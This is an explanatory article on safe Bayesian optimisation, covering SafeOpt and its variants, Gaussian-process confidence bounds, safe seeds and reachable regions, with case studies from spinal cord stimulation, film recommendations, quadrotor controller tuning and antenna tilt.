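# Safe Bayesian optimisation with measured or comparative feedback under unknown safety constraints

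## Improving by trial and error when every trial must be safe

Safe Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for tuning a system by experiment when a bad experiment does harm. Bayesian optimisation searches for the maximum of an unknown function by fitting a probabilistic model to the trials made so far, using the model to choose the next trial, and repeating. It suits problems in which each trial takes a lot of time or money and nobody can write the function down. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) traces the method back to at least 1964. The safe variant adds the rule that no trial may fall below a stated level of safety. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) traces this variant to a 2015 algorithm named SafeOpt.

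*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) describes work with a patient paralysed in all four limbs by a spinal cord injury. An electrode with 32 channels stimulates the spinal cord to try to restore some ability to grip. Clinicians can vary the pattern across the channels, the frequency and the amplitude. No formula predicts which combination will help this patient, so they can only learn what a setting does by trying it. A bad setting often hurts and may set back the patient's rehabilitation.

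The same problem arises with machines. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), tuned the controller of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. A controller that reacts strongly to errors may follow the desired path closely on average and still overshoot, pushing the motors past their allowed limits. Performance and safety therefore need to be measured separately.

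### Every trial, or only the last one

Let $D$ be the set of available settings. The utility function $f$ gives the usefulness of each setting, and one or more safety functions $g_1,\dots,g_n$ give the quantities that must stay high enough, each with its own threshold $h_i$. Sui and colleagues write the problem as

$$\max_{x \in D} f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x) \ge h_i \;\text{ for } i = 1,\dots,n.$$

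Nobody knows $f$ or the $g_i$ in advance. Trial $t$ uses a setting $x_t$ and returns noisy information about the values of $f$ and the $g_i$ at $x_t$. A setting is safe if it meets every threshold.

Read literally, the formula constrains only the final solution. The safe version of the problem also requires $g_i(x_t) \ge h_i$ for every trial $t$, including trials made only to learn something. Constrained Bayesian optimisation is the weaker problem, in which only the final solution has to satisfy the constraints. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) makes the same distinction. A safe method has to infer the boundary of the safe region from trials inside it, whereas a constrained method can also use trials outside it.

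Which of the two a problem calls for depends on the consequences of a violation. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) separates feasibility constraints from safety constraints on this basis. A recipe that breaks a feasibility constraint, such as a design requirement, is only useless, but one that breaks a safety constraint causes equipment failure or injury. The paper also gives the problem a budget of failures, after which the search has to stop. This budget may be fairly large for a compute-intensive simulation that sometimes crashes, but it is zero for a patient. Fiedler and colleagues add that a robot that can fall over without damage belongs with the simulation, and that a method that forbids all falls is the wrong tool for it, because a few falls permit bolder exploration, which may produce a better controller.

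Because readings are noisy, a method can guarantee zero failures only with high probability. The usual guarantee allows a failure probability of $\delta$, say 0.05, for the entire run. This is much stronger than allowing the same probability for each trial. Even if each of 100 independent trials were safe with probability 0.99, only about 37% of runs would have no unsafe trial.

### One reading, worked through

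To judge a setting before trying it, the search needs some link between that setting and the ones already tried. Nearly all of these methods get the link from a Gaussian process, a probability model over whole functions. Its main ingredient is the kernel $k(x,x')$, which fixes how strongly the values at two settings go together. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

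where the length scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two settings can be before a reading at one has little bearing on the other.

Suppose the search has made $t$ trials at $x_1,\dots,x_t$ with readings $y = (y_1,\dots,y_t)$. Let $K_t$ be the table of kernel values between all pairs of tried settings, $k_t(x)$ the list of kernel values between them and a new setting $x$, and $\lambda$ the noise variance used in the model. With a prior mean of zero, the updated mean and variance at $x$ are

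$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^{\top}(K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} y,$$
$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^{\top}(K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance starts at its prior value and falls near settings already tried. The variance formula does not include the readings $y$, so with the kernel held fixed, a surprising result reduces the variance by the same amount as an expected one.

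The search uses these two numbers to compute an interval, $\mu_t(x) \pm \beta\,\sigma_t(x)$, where the confidence factor $\beta$ is the number of standard deviations on each side. A setting passes the safety check if the lower end of its interval is at least $h$, that is, if $\mu_t(x) - \beta\sigma_t(x) \ge h$.

The following example uses one safety function with threshold 0, one dial $x$, a length scale of 0.4, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.0025 and $\beta = 2$. A single trial at $x = 0$ returns 0.8. With one reading, the matrices are single numbers, so the formulas become $\mu(x) = 0.8\,k(x,0)/1.0025$ and $\sigma^2(x) = 1 - k(x,0)^2/1.0025$.

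| Setting $x$ | Kernel value | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.70 | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.969 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.27 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.882 | 0.70 | 0.47 | −0.24 | no |
| 0.4 | 0.607 | 0.48 | 0.80 | −1.11 | no |
| 1.0 | 0.044 | 0.04 | 1.00 | −1.96 | no |

The mean hardly changes between $x = 0.1$ and $x = 0.2$, but the standard deviation nearly doubles, which rules out the second setting. The cut-off is at about $x = 0.15$, and no setting beyond it can be tried for now, even though the model's best guess for $x = 0.2$ is 0.70, which would be comfortably safe.

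A safe search rules out settings that are too uncertain, whereas an ordinary search favours them because they might turn out to be excellent. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) analysed the rule of trying whichever setting has the highest upper bound, $\mu + \beta\sigma$. If the function in the table were also the one to maximise, that rule would next pick a setting near $x = 0.56$, where the interval runs from about −1.55 to 2.15.

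The example also shows how much the safety test depends on the kernel. If we keep the same reading but double the length scale to 0.8, the setting $x = 0.2$ passes with a lower bound of 0.27. Doubling the length scale changes only our assumption about how fast the function can vary, not the patient or the machine.

### How wide the interval has to be

The example took $\beta = 2$ without justification. For a single normally distributed quantity, two standard deviations on each side cover about 95% of the probability, but the search uses an interval at every setting after every trial. It then acts on the intervals whose lower ends look good, so an interval that is too high at an unsafe setting can lead the search to try that setting.

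A grid of 625 settings and a run of 100 trials already make 62,500 intervals. If each missed with the normal probability of 4.6%, some 2,800 of them would miss. The misses would come in clumps, since neighbouring settings share their errors, so the count is no forecast of harm. It does show how little the coverage of one interval settles about a run. What the safety argument needs is a factor $\beta_t$ for which

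$$\Pr\Big(|g(x) - \mu_{t-1}(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)\ \text{ for all } x \in D \text{ and all } t \ge 1\Big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

If this holds, no unsafe setting ever passes, whatever order the search takes and however it picks its next trial.

Srinivas and colleagues derive such a factor directly when the number of settings is finite and the unknown function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. They add up the probabilities of a miss over all settings and rounds, and widen the intervals until the total is at most $\delta$. The multiplier in round $t$ is then $\sqrt{2\log(|D|\pi^2t^2/6\delta)}$. For 625 settings and $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 4.5 in the first round and 6.2 in the hundredth, both well above 2.

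The trouble is the random draw. There is one patient, with one fixed response to stimulation, and the only randomness is in the readings. For a fixed function, the theory swaps the random draw for a limit on how complicated the function may be, measured by its RKHS norm. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the collection of functions that a given kernel generates.) The building blocks are bumps, copies of the kernel centred at different settings. A function built as $f(x) = \sum_n \alpha_n k(x,x_n)$ has the squared norm

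$$\|f\|_k^2 = \sum_n \sum_m \alpha_n \alpha_m\, k(x_n,x_m),$$

and the rest of the collection consists of limits of such sums. With the kernel from the example, a function that equals 0.8 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 0.2$ can have a norm as low as 0.82. A function that drops from 0.8 to −0.8 over the same distance needs a norm of at least 3.3. So an assumption that the norm is at most 2 rules out a cliff of that kind before the first trial.

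This assumption is not quite equivalent to modelling the function with a Gaussian process, although Sui and colleagues present it that way. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a random draw from the process has infinite norm with probability one, because such draws are rougher than any function in the RKHS. A guarantee proved under one assumption therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

The Lipschitz constant $L$ is a related and more tangible limit. It is the largest rate at which a function can change per unit of distance, so $|g(x) - g(x')| \le L\,d(x,x')$, where $d$ is the distance between settings. If the safety value at some setting is at least 0.7 above the threshold and $L = 2.5$, then every setting within 0.28 of it is also safe. For smooth kernels, a norm bound implies a Lipschitz bound. For the squared-exponential kernel with one dial, the steepest possible slope is the norm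 divided by the length scale, so a norm of 2 and a length scale of 0.4 cap the slope at 5. Engineers often have some idea of how sharply a response could change, but hardly anyone has an intuition for an RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues consider a bound on the norm very difficult to derive from reasonable prior knowledge.

One more quantity enters the width, the maximum information gain $\gamma_t$. It is the most that any $t$ readings could reveal about the function under the model:

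$$\gamma_t = \max_{A \subset D,\ |A| = t}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\!\left(I + \lambda^{-1}K_A\right),$$

with $K_A$ the table of kernel values among the settings in $A$. In the worked example the first reading is worth about 3.0 units (natural logarithms). A second reading at the same place adds only 0.35, whereas a second reading one unit away adds another 3.0, because the two settings have almost nothing to do with each other. Smooth kernels make for small gains, since readings soon begin to repeat one another. Srinivas and colleagues show that $\gamma_T$ grows no faster than $(\log T)^{d+1}$ for the squared-exponential kernel with $d$ dials. For the rougher Matérn kernels their bound grows like a power of $T$.

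With these pieces in hand, the standard choice of confidence factor is

$$\beta_t = B + \sigma\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \log(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

Here $B$ is an upper bound on the RKHS norm, $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability, and $\sigma$ without an argument describes the measurement noise, which is assumed to be $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The formula comes from *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017), which proves that the resulting interval holds at all settings and times simultaneously.

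Their proof splits the error of the fitted mean into two parts, which correspond to the two terms of the formula. Even with perfect readings, the fitted mean would differ from the true function away from the tried settings, by at most the norm times $\sigma_{t-1}(x)$, which gives the first term, $B$. The second term accounts for noise in the readings and changes little with $\delta$. Provided that $B$ is right, cutting the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.0005 at $\gamma_{t-1} = 10$ requires widening this term by only about 15%.

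If $B$ is wrong, the formula does not guarantee safety. This matters less in ordinary optimisation, where Srinivas and colleagues note that one can start from a guess and double it as needed. A safe search can't do this, because a first guess that is too low makes the intervals too narrow, and the first sign of the error may be an unsafe trial. The form of the bound also matters. Sui and colleagues state it as $\|f\|_k^2 \le B$, while the theorem they rely on uses $\|f\|_k \le B$. The difference makes the intervals too narrow when $B$ is below 1 but is harmless otherwise.

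Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem also requires the model's noise variance to be set to $\lambda = 1 + 2/T$ for a run of $T$ trials, which is slightly above 1, however small the real noise is. The worked example used 0.0025, so its intervals do not carry this guarantee. With $\lambda = 1$, the mean at $x = 0$ drops to 0.40 and the standard deviation rises to 0.71. Any function that reaches 0.8 has a norm of at least 0.8 here, so $\beta$ is at least 0.8 and the lower bound at the tried setting is −0.17 or worse. With $B = 1$, $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it takes three readings of 0.8 at the same setting before the lower bound there rises above zero. Because of this sort of conservatism, most implementations replace $\beta$ with a constant such as 2 or 3, which, as Fiedler and colleagues stress, gives up the guarantee.

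### Where the search can start, and how far it can get

Before any trial, the model in the example has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. Every interval runs from −2 to 2, so every lower bound is below the threshold and the search may not try any setting. Sui and colleagues therefore assume a safe seed, which is one or more settings known to be safe before the search begins. Giving the model a high prior mean would also let the search start, but it would mean assuming that untested settings are safe, which is a much stronger assumption than that one or two are.

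In medicine, the seed consists of well-studied therapies, and the first new trials stay close to them. For a machine, it may be the controller already in use. After a decade of refinements, the methods still need a seed. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) replaces the standard intervals with a different construction but still assumes a non-empty set of safe parameters. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes mobile network antennas, builds its starting set from experience with other antenna problems. This makes the seed easier to obtain, but its safety then depends on how similar the old and new problems are.

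The seed also limits which settings the search can reach. Suppose low amplitudes are safe, middle amplitudes cause pain, and a band of high amplitudes is safe again and contains the best setting. Nothing in the problem statement excludes this case. Starting from the low end, the search certifies settings by working outwards from those already accepted as safe. Under the Lipschitz rule, it can certify a neighbourhood around each accepted setting, and if $L$ is correct that neighbourhood contains no unsafe setting. The neighbourhoods can overlap and spread, but on a dial they cannot cross the painful stretch, because one of them would have to include part of it.

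Sui and colleagues therefore change the goal from finding the best setting in $D$ to finding the best one in the reachable safe region, which is everything the search can certify as safe, step by step from the seed, at a stated accuracy $\epsilon$. For the patient, success means finding the best therapy connected to the starting ones by a path of safe therapies. A better therapy may exist on the other side of a gap. The search could find it from a second seed on that side, but not by running more trials from the same seed.

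### Numbers and comparisons

So far each trial has returned a number, which is called absolute feedback. A trial of the setting $x_t$ returns $y_t = f(x_t) + n_t$, where $f(x_t)$ is the true utility and $n_t$ is noise. The number could be a force sensor reading in a gripping test or the tracking error of a quadrotor.

Comfort is harder to rate on a scale. A patient who rates a stimulation at 6 today may have meant something else by 6 last week. Stenger and colleagues expect people to find it much harder to score a performance than to decide which of two was better. They add that an engineer who has to invent a formula for a quality such as comfort ends up tediously tuning the formula instead of the controller. Preference feedback avoids both problems. The person experiences two settings $x$ and $x'$, a pairing known as a duel, and reports only which one was better.

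People are not perfectly consistent in such judgements, least of all when the two settings are nearly equal. A link function captures this by turning the two utilities into the probability that the person prefers $x$ to $x'$. The common logit link is

$$\Pr(x \text{ preferred to } x') = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(f(x') - f(x)\big)}.$$

If the two utilities are equal, $x$ has a 50% probability of winning a duel. If its utility is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%.

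Each answer carries less information than a number. With yes-or-no answers, the updated model is also not a Gaussian process, so the formulas for the mean and variance are no longer exact and practitioners use approximations. The confidence factor $\beta_t$ above is likewise based on numerical readings with additive noise.

The link function depends only on the difference $f(x) - f(x')$, so adding 10 to the utility of every setting leaves every preference probability unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show that one stimulation is better than another without showing whether either is tolerable; a patient can prefer the less painful of two painful settings. The safety threshold $h$ is a fixed level, so checking $g(x) \ge h$ requires feedback tied to that level, such as a measurement or a statement that a setting was acceptable, even when duels provide all the information about usefulness.

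## SafeOpt: extending a set of trials known to be safe

SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, keeps a list of settings that it has certified as safe and tries only settings from that list. The list starts with only the safe seed. SafeOpt uses some trials to find the best setting on the list and others to extend the list.

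This original version uses a single function $f$ for both the objective and safety. A trial of $x$ returns a noisy reading of $f(x)$, the goal is to find the setting with the highest $f(x)$, and a setting is safe if $f(x) \ge h$. This suits a film recommender, where a bad recommendation is a film the user dislikes, but it suits an aircraft less well, and a later version uses separate functions for the objective and safety. The user has to supply a finite set $D$ of settings, a Gaussian process model, a Lipschitz constant $L$, a seed set $S_0$ and the threshold $h$.

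### One round of the search

Each round starts by updating the interval at every setting. The model supplies $Q_t(x) = [\mu_{t-1}(x) \pm \beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x)]$, and SafeOpt keeps only the part of it that overlaps with all the earlier intervals at the same setting:

$$C_t(x) = C_{t-1}(x) \cap Q_t(x).$$

Before the first trial, $C_0(x)$ is $[h,\infty)$ for the seed settings and the whole real line for the others. If every $Q_t(x)$ contains the true value, so does their intersection. Because of the intersection, $C_t(x)$ can never grow. Its lower end is $\ell_t(x)$, its upper end is $u_t(x)$ and its width is $w_t(x)$. Since $\ell_t(x)$ never falls, a setting that SafeOpt has certified stays certified. An empty intersection would mean that at least one of the intervals had missed the true value, but the published algorithm has no step for that case.

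The certified safe set comes next. SafeOpt takes each setting $x$ that it had already certified, assumes the worst value its interval allows, and lets the function fall from there as steeply as $L$ permits:

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{x' \in D : \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h\}.$$

To find the expanders, it repeats the calculation with the best value instead of the worst. Let $e_t(x)$ be the number of settings $x'$ outside $S_t$ for which $u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$. The expanders are the certified settings for which this number is above zero:

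$$G_t = \{x \in S_t : e_t(x) > 0\}.$$

The potential maximisers are the certified settings that could still turn out to be the best:

$$M_t = \{x \in S_t : u_t(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_t} \ell_t(x')\}.$$

For example, if some certified setting has a lower bound of 0.9, a setting with the interval $[0.2, 0.8]$ can't be the best, so it drops out of $M_t$, though it may still be an expander. SafeOpt then tries whichever member of $G_t \cup M_t$ has the widest interval, adds the reading to the model and starts again.

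Suppose the threshold is 0, $L = 2$, the settings on the dial are 0.1 apart, and trials at $x = 0$ have narrowed the interval there to $[0.6, 1.0]$. The value at $x = 0$ is then at least 0.6 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it stays at or above zero for a distance of $0.6/2 = 0.3$, and SafeOpt certifies every setting within 0.3. If the value were 1.0, the top of the interval, that distance would be 0.5. More readings at $x = 0$ might therefore certify the settings 0.4 and 0.5 away, which makes $x = 0$ an expander. If those readings narrowed the interval to $[0.6, 0.7]$ instead, the distance could be at most 0.35. The dial has no setting between 0.3 and 0.35, so $x = 0$ would stop being an expander.

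The next trial should probably be at $x = 0.3$, which is certified but untried, rather than at $x = 0$ again. Suppose the interval at $x = 0.3$ is $[-0.5, 1.3]$. Its lower end is below the threshold, but the setting remains certified because the certificate rests on the reading at $x = 0$ and the limit on the slope. The interval is 1.8 wide, against 0.4 at $x = 0$, and in the best case a trial there would certify settings up to 0.65 further out. If the trial narrows the interval to $[0.5, 0.7]$, SafeOpt certifies another 0.25 in that direction, which on this dial means every setting up to $x = 0.5$. Early trials therefore tend to fall at the edge of the certified set.

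The search can stop once the widest interval in $G_t \cup M_t$ is no wider than the user's desired accuracy $\epsilon$. It returns the certified setting with the highest lower bound.

### The safety proof

The proof goes by induction over the rounds. Assume that all the intervals contain the true values, at every setting and in every round, which has probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\beta_t$ is large enough. In round 0 the certified settings are the seed, which is safe by assumption. Now suppose that everything in $S_{t-1}$ is safe and that SafeOpt certifies a setting $x'$ in round $t$. Some $x$ in $S_{t-1}$ must then satisfy

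$$h \;\le\; \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \;\le\; f(x) - L\,d(x,x') \;\le\; f(x').$$

The left inequality is the certification rule. The middle one holds because the interval at $x$ contains $f(x)$, and the right one holds because $L$ limits how far $f$ can fall between $x$ and $x'$. So $x'$ is safe, and so is every trial, since all trials come from $S_t$.

This argument holds whichever certified setting the search tries. Picking at random from $S_t$ would be just as safe, and expanders and maximisers only affect how quickly the search makes progress. However, the argument depends on $L$ and on the intervals. If the function is steeper somewhere than $L$ allows, the last inequality can fail even when every interval contains the true value.

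The intervals come at a high price in the original theorem. In the notation used here, Sui and colleagues set

$$\beta_t^2 = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ bounds the squared RKHS norm. In the one-dial example of the previous section, with $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this makes the interval after a single reading about 300 standard deviations wide on each side. The model's lower bound at the very setting that returned 0.8 would be around −14. The factor from Chowdhury and Gopalan, which came two years later, is far smaller, and later versions of SafeOpt use it.

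### What the search converges to

Suppose the search could learn $f$ to within $\epsilon$ at every setting in some safe set $S$. The Lipschitz rule would then allow it to certify

$$R_\epsilon(S) = S \cup \{x \in D : \text{some } x' \in S \text{ has } f(x') - \epsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge h\}.$$

Apply $R_\epsilon$ to the seed, then to the result, and so on until nothing new appears. What remains is the reachable safe region, $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$. The $\epsilon$ is there because a finite number of noisy readings never pins a value down exactly. The target of the search is the highest utility in this region,

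$$f^*_\epsilon = \max_{x \in \bar R_\epsilon(S_0)} f(x),$$

and the theorem guarantees that after enough trials SafeOpt's answer is within $\epsilon$ of it, with the same probability $1-\delta$ that covers safety.

This target may be far below the best safe setting in $D$, and the theorem puts no limit on the difference. Gaps in the safe region can cause this, and so can the choice of $L$. On a dial whose settings are a distance $s$ apart, the search can move on from a setting only if the value there is at least $h + \epsilon + Ls$. With $s = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, that means 0.25 above the threshold if $L = 2$, but 0.55 above it with a more cautious $L = 5$. So a cautious $L$ slows the search and can also shrink the region it will ever reach. A finer dial helps, but it adds more settings to work through.

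The convergence proof is a counting argument. As long as the certified set stays the same, the expanders and maximisers can only become fewer and their intervals narrower. After some number of trials all of those intervals are narrower than $\epsilon$. At that point either the set grows, or it already contains all of $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$ and the search has found a near-best setting. The set can't grow more often than there are settings to add. Putting this together gives a sufficient number of trials $t^*$, the smallest for which

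$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{C_1\big(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1\big)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma^{-2})}.$$

With 100 reachable settings, $\epsilon = 0.1$, noise of 0.05, $B = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma$ held at 10, $t^*$ is about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ under the original $\beta_t$ and still around 400,000 under the later confidence factor. Holding $\gamma$ fixed understates $t^*$, because $\gamma$ grows with the number of trials. Nobody will run that many trials on a patient or an aircraft, so the theorem is useful for knowing where the search is heading but not for planning how long it will take.

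Reaching the global optimum requires stronger assumptions. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) assumes a larger seed of settings known to be safe, which keeps the search from getting confined to one part of the safe region. For linear constraints, the size of this seed has to grow only in proportion to the number of parameters. *GoSafe* (2021) keeps the small seed but samples settings anywhere, including far from the certified ones. It monitors the machine's state during each run and switches to a safe backup controller if the state reaches the border of the region known to be safe. This works only if a constraint violation develops slowly enough for the switch to prevent it.

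### Random functions and films

Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt on functions that match its assumptions. They drew 100 functions from a Gaussian process on a square grid of $50 \times 50 = 2{,}500$ settings and started from 100 random safe seeds per function. Each run had 100 trials. They estimated $L$ from the slopes of other functions drawn from the same process.

They compared SafeOpt with two other methods. GP-UCB, the rule that Srinivas and colleagues analysed, ignores safety. Safe-UCB applies the same rule only to certified settings, so it is the obvious simpler alternative to SafeOpt. Both safe methods were very unlikely to try anything below the threshold, while a number of GP-UCB's trials were unsafe. GP-UCB also found better settings than the best one that could be reached safely, as expected of a search that can cross the safety boundary.

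On average, SafeOpt ended closer to the best reachable value than Safe-UCB did, because Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck on a local peak. Settings near the edge of the certified set often have values only just above the threshold, so Safe-UCB, which favours high values, tends not to try them. Without those readings, the certified set does not grow enough to include a higher peak.

Since the test functions came from the same kind of model that SafeOpt fits, this experiment doesn't test what happens when the model is wrong. The film experiment comes closer to doing so. It used the MovieLens-100k data, which contain ratings from 1 to 5 by 943 users for 1,682 films. Sui and colleagues used one group of users to describe each film by 20 numbers and to learn how tastes vary. This gave a Gaussian process over a new user's ratings. The threshold was the mean of all ratings. The algorithms could recommend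 only films that the user had rated, and each run had up to 300 recommendations.

One user's run started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all above the threshold. GP-UCB recommended *Star Wars*, *Men in Black*, *A Close Shave* and *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, the last of which fell below the threshold. Across all users, GP-UCB broke the constraint much sooner than the safe methods. SafeOpt covered slightly more of the reachable films than Safe-UCB. Both made unsafe recommendations, but very rarely.

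As a test of optimisation the film data are weak. With only five possible ratings, all three methods soon found a film with the top reachable score, so what separates them is almost entirely safety. (A third test, on recordings of spinal stimulation in rats, ranked the methods in much the same way.)

### Separating safety from performance

One function can't play both parts when performance and safety conflict. SafeOpt-MC, the version for multiple constraints in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, therefore gives the utility $f$ and each safety function $g_i$ its own intervals. Every trial returns one reading for each of them. The certified set becomes

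$$S_t = \bigcap_{i=1}^{n}\ \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{x' \in D : \ell^i_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h_i\},$$

where $\ell^i_t$ is the lower bound for $g_i$. A setting needs a certificate for every safety function, but the certificates can come from different neighbours. One earlier trial may show that the motors will stay within their limits at $x'$, and another that the aircraft will keep clear of the wall.

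The potential maximisers now depend only on $f$ and the expanders only on the $g_i$. SafeOpt-MC tries the member of either set that has the widest interval for any of the functions. Widths in metres and in radians per second aren't comparable, so the paper suggests rescaling them first. SafeOpt-MC also no longer enforces a minimum performance unless the user adds one as a constraint, so it may try a setting that is safe but performs terribly.

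The theory needs little change. The proof treats $f$ and the $g_i$ as one function with an extra input that selects which of them to read. It assumes a norm bound for this combined function, and the chain of inequalities above then applies to each $g_i$. With three functions, 100 trials yield 300 readings, so the formulas use the information gain for 300 readings.

### Dropping the Lipschitz constant

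$L$ is awkward in practice. If it's too low, the search may try unsafe settings, and if it's too high, the search hardly moves. The kernel already encodes how fast the function can change, so specifying $L$ as well means stating a similar assumption twice. The practical variant of SafeOpt-MC leaves it out and certifies a setting directly if the model's own lower bound there meets the threshold:

$$S_t = S_0 \cup \{x \in D : \ell^i_t(x) \ge h_i \text{ for all } i\}.$$

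The worked example in the previous section used this test, which certified settings up to about 0.15. The Lipschitz rule with $L = 5$ would have certified settings up to 0.14.

Expanders need a new definition, because the old one used $L$. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), who introduced this variant in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, refit the model as if a noise-free trial at a candidate $x$ had returned the upper bound $u_t(x)$. If any new settings then pass, $x$ is an expander. Refitting for every candidate is slow, so they check candidates from the widest interval to the narrowest and stop at the first expander. They can also skip any candidate whose interval is narrower than that of the most uncertain potential maximiser, since the search wouldn't choose it anyway.

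The safety guarantee still holds after this change. If the intervals contain the true values, any setting whose lower bound meets the threshold is safe, so the proof needs no slope argument. The convergence proof no longer holds, because its counting argument relied on a certified set that only grows. This variant also stops intersecting the intervals, so a lower-than-expected reading can pull a setting's lower bound back under the threshold and remove that setting from the certified set.

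Sui and colleagues had already pointed out in the original SafeOpt paper that the algorithm can certify a setting if it passes either the Lipschitz rule or the direct test. The convergence theorem still holds, but the formula for $t^*$ then uses the number of all settings in $D$ instead of the number of reachable settings, which makes the bound worse.

Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) proved convergence without $L$ in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*. They use the Gaussian process to define the reachable region as what the search could certify from the seed under every well-behaved model. Instead of using the expander rule, their method looks for the pair of a certified setting $x$ and an uncertified setting $z$ for which a reading at $x$ would reveal the most about whether $z$ is safe. The method needs no grid, and they prove that it learns the value of the best reachable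 setting to any accuracy. They still assume the norm bound $B$.

### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause ran the Lipschitz-free variant on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small commercial quadrotor. In their first experiment, which both papers report, the quadrotor had to move one metre sideways in each five-second flight. A simple controller calculated the desired tilt from the position error and the velocity, using one gain for each. These two gains were the settings, on a grid of 10,000 combinations between −0.6 and 0.1. The researchers deliberately included positive gains, which were certain to cause a crash.

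The search started from the gains (−0.4, −0.4), which gave stable but poor flight. A controller counted as safe if it did not perform much worse than this starting controller. The safety threshold had to be a little below the starting controller's performance, because otherwise the search could not have certified any neighbouring controllers as safe. The confidence factor was fixed at 2, and the length scale of 0.05 meant that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could make a large difference to performance.

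In 30 flights the search tried no unsafe gains. Its first three trials were close together near the seed. It then spread out more coarsely and finally concentrated around the best gains. The flight paths improved, with the tuned controller moving the aircraft quickly and smoothly to its new position. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started at (0.1, 0.1), where the model was least certain, and those gains make the aircraft unstable.

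The second experiment in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* used a more sophisticated controller with two different settings, a time constant and a damping ratio. A small time constant makes the controller react aggressively. Performance was now measured by tracking error alone, whereas the first experiment had also penalised large tilts and control inputs. With safety again defined by performance, the search moved towards time constants as low as 0.3, because aggressive settings make the quadrotor follow its target more closely. These settings also amplify measurement noise. The quadrotor crashed badly, and the researchers stopped the run.

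The search certified only tracking error, which is a poor measure of how close the aircraft is to losing control, so a better model or wider intervals wouldn't have fixed this. A quadrotor that oscillates around its target rotates fast, so the researchers added a second safety function that required the angular velocity to stay below 0.5 radians per second. This limit left little room, because the manoeuvre is hard to fly at less than 0.4. With the added constraint, the search stopped short of the dangerous region. It found that more damping allowed a slightly smaller time constant, and so better tracking, without breaking the limit.

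In the third experiment, the aircraft had to follow a circle of one-metre radius at one metre per second. The constraints were the same limit on angular velocity and a tracking error of at most 0.2 metres. The starting controller lagged and flew too small a circle, but the tuned one followed the path much more closely. The search again evaluated only safe settings.

The researchers then used these flights as the starting point for higher speeds. They treated speed as a context, a variable that the search takes as given, and extended the kernel so that readings at one speed also informed the model at similar speeds. At each step they chose the highest speed at which at least one setting was safe according to the model. They reached 1.8 metres per second, beyond which the tracking constraint would have been violated. The best settings were aggressive at low speed and became gentler as speed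 increased.

These experiments show that the method can tune a real machine in a few dozen trials. They are weaker evidence for the probability guarantee, because using a fixed factor of 2 gives up that guarantee, and fixed factors have led to violations elsewhere. As a precaution, the researchers set the length scales and variances before the first flight and kept them fixed. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation often fits these to the data during the search, but the data come from places that the model selected, so the resulting intervals may no longer contain the true function.

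### Where a seed comes from

For a robot, a seed that performs poorly is often easy to get from a simulation or an engineer's experience. It can also come from results on an easier version of the same task, as in the speed experiment. The guarantee for contexts requires that, at every new speed, at least one setting already be certified as safe. If none is, the algorithm should stop and ask an expert.

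*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, by two researchers at Ericsson, takes this further by using data from other antennas. The task is to tune an antenna's tilt without leaving too many users with poor coverage. An expert supplies one safe tilt. The method, CoSBO, then finds the most similar antenna among those that operators have already tuned. Because the new antenna has no tilt data yet, CoSBO compares how the antennas responded to another parameter, beam width. It copies ten tilt readings from the best match into the new antenna's model, then runs the Lipschitz-free form of SafeOpt-MC.

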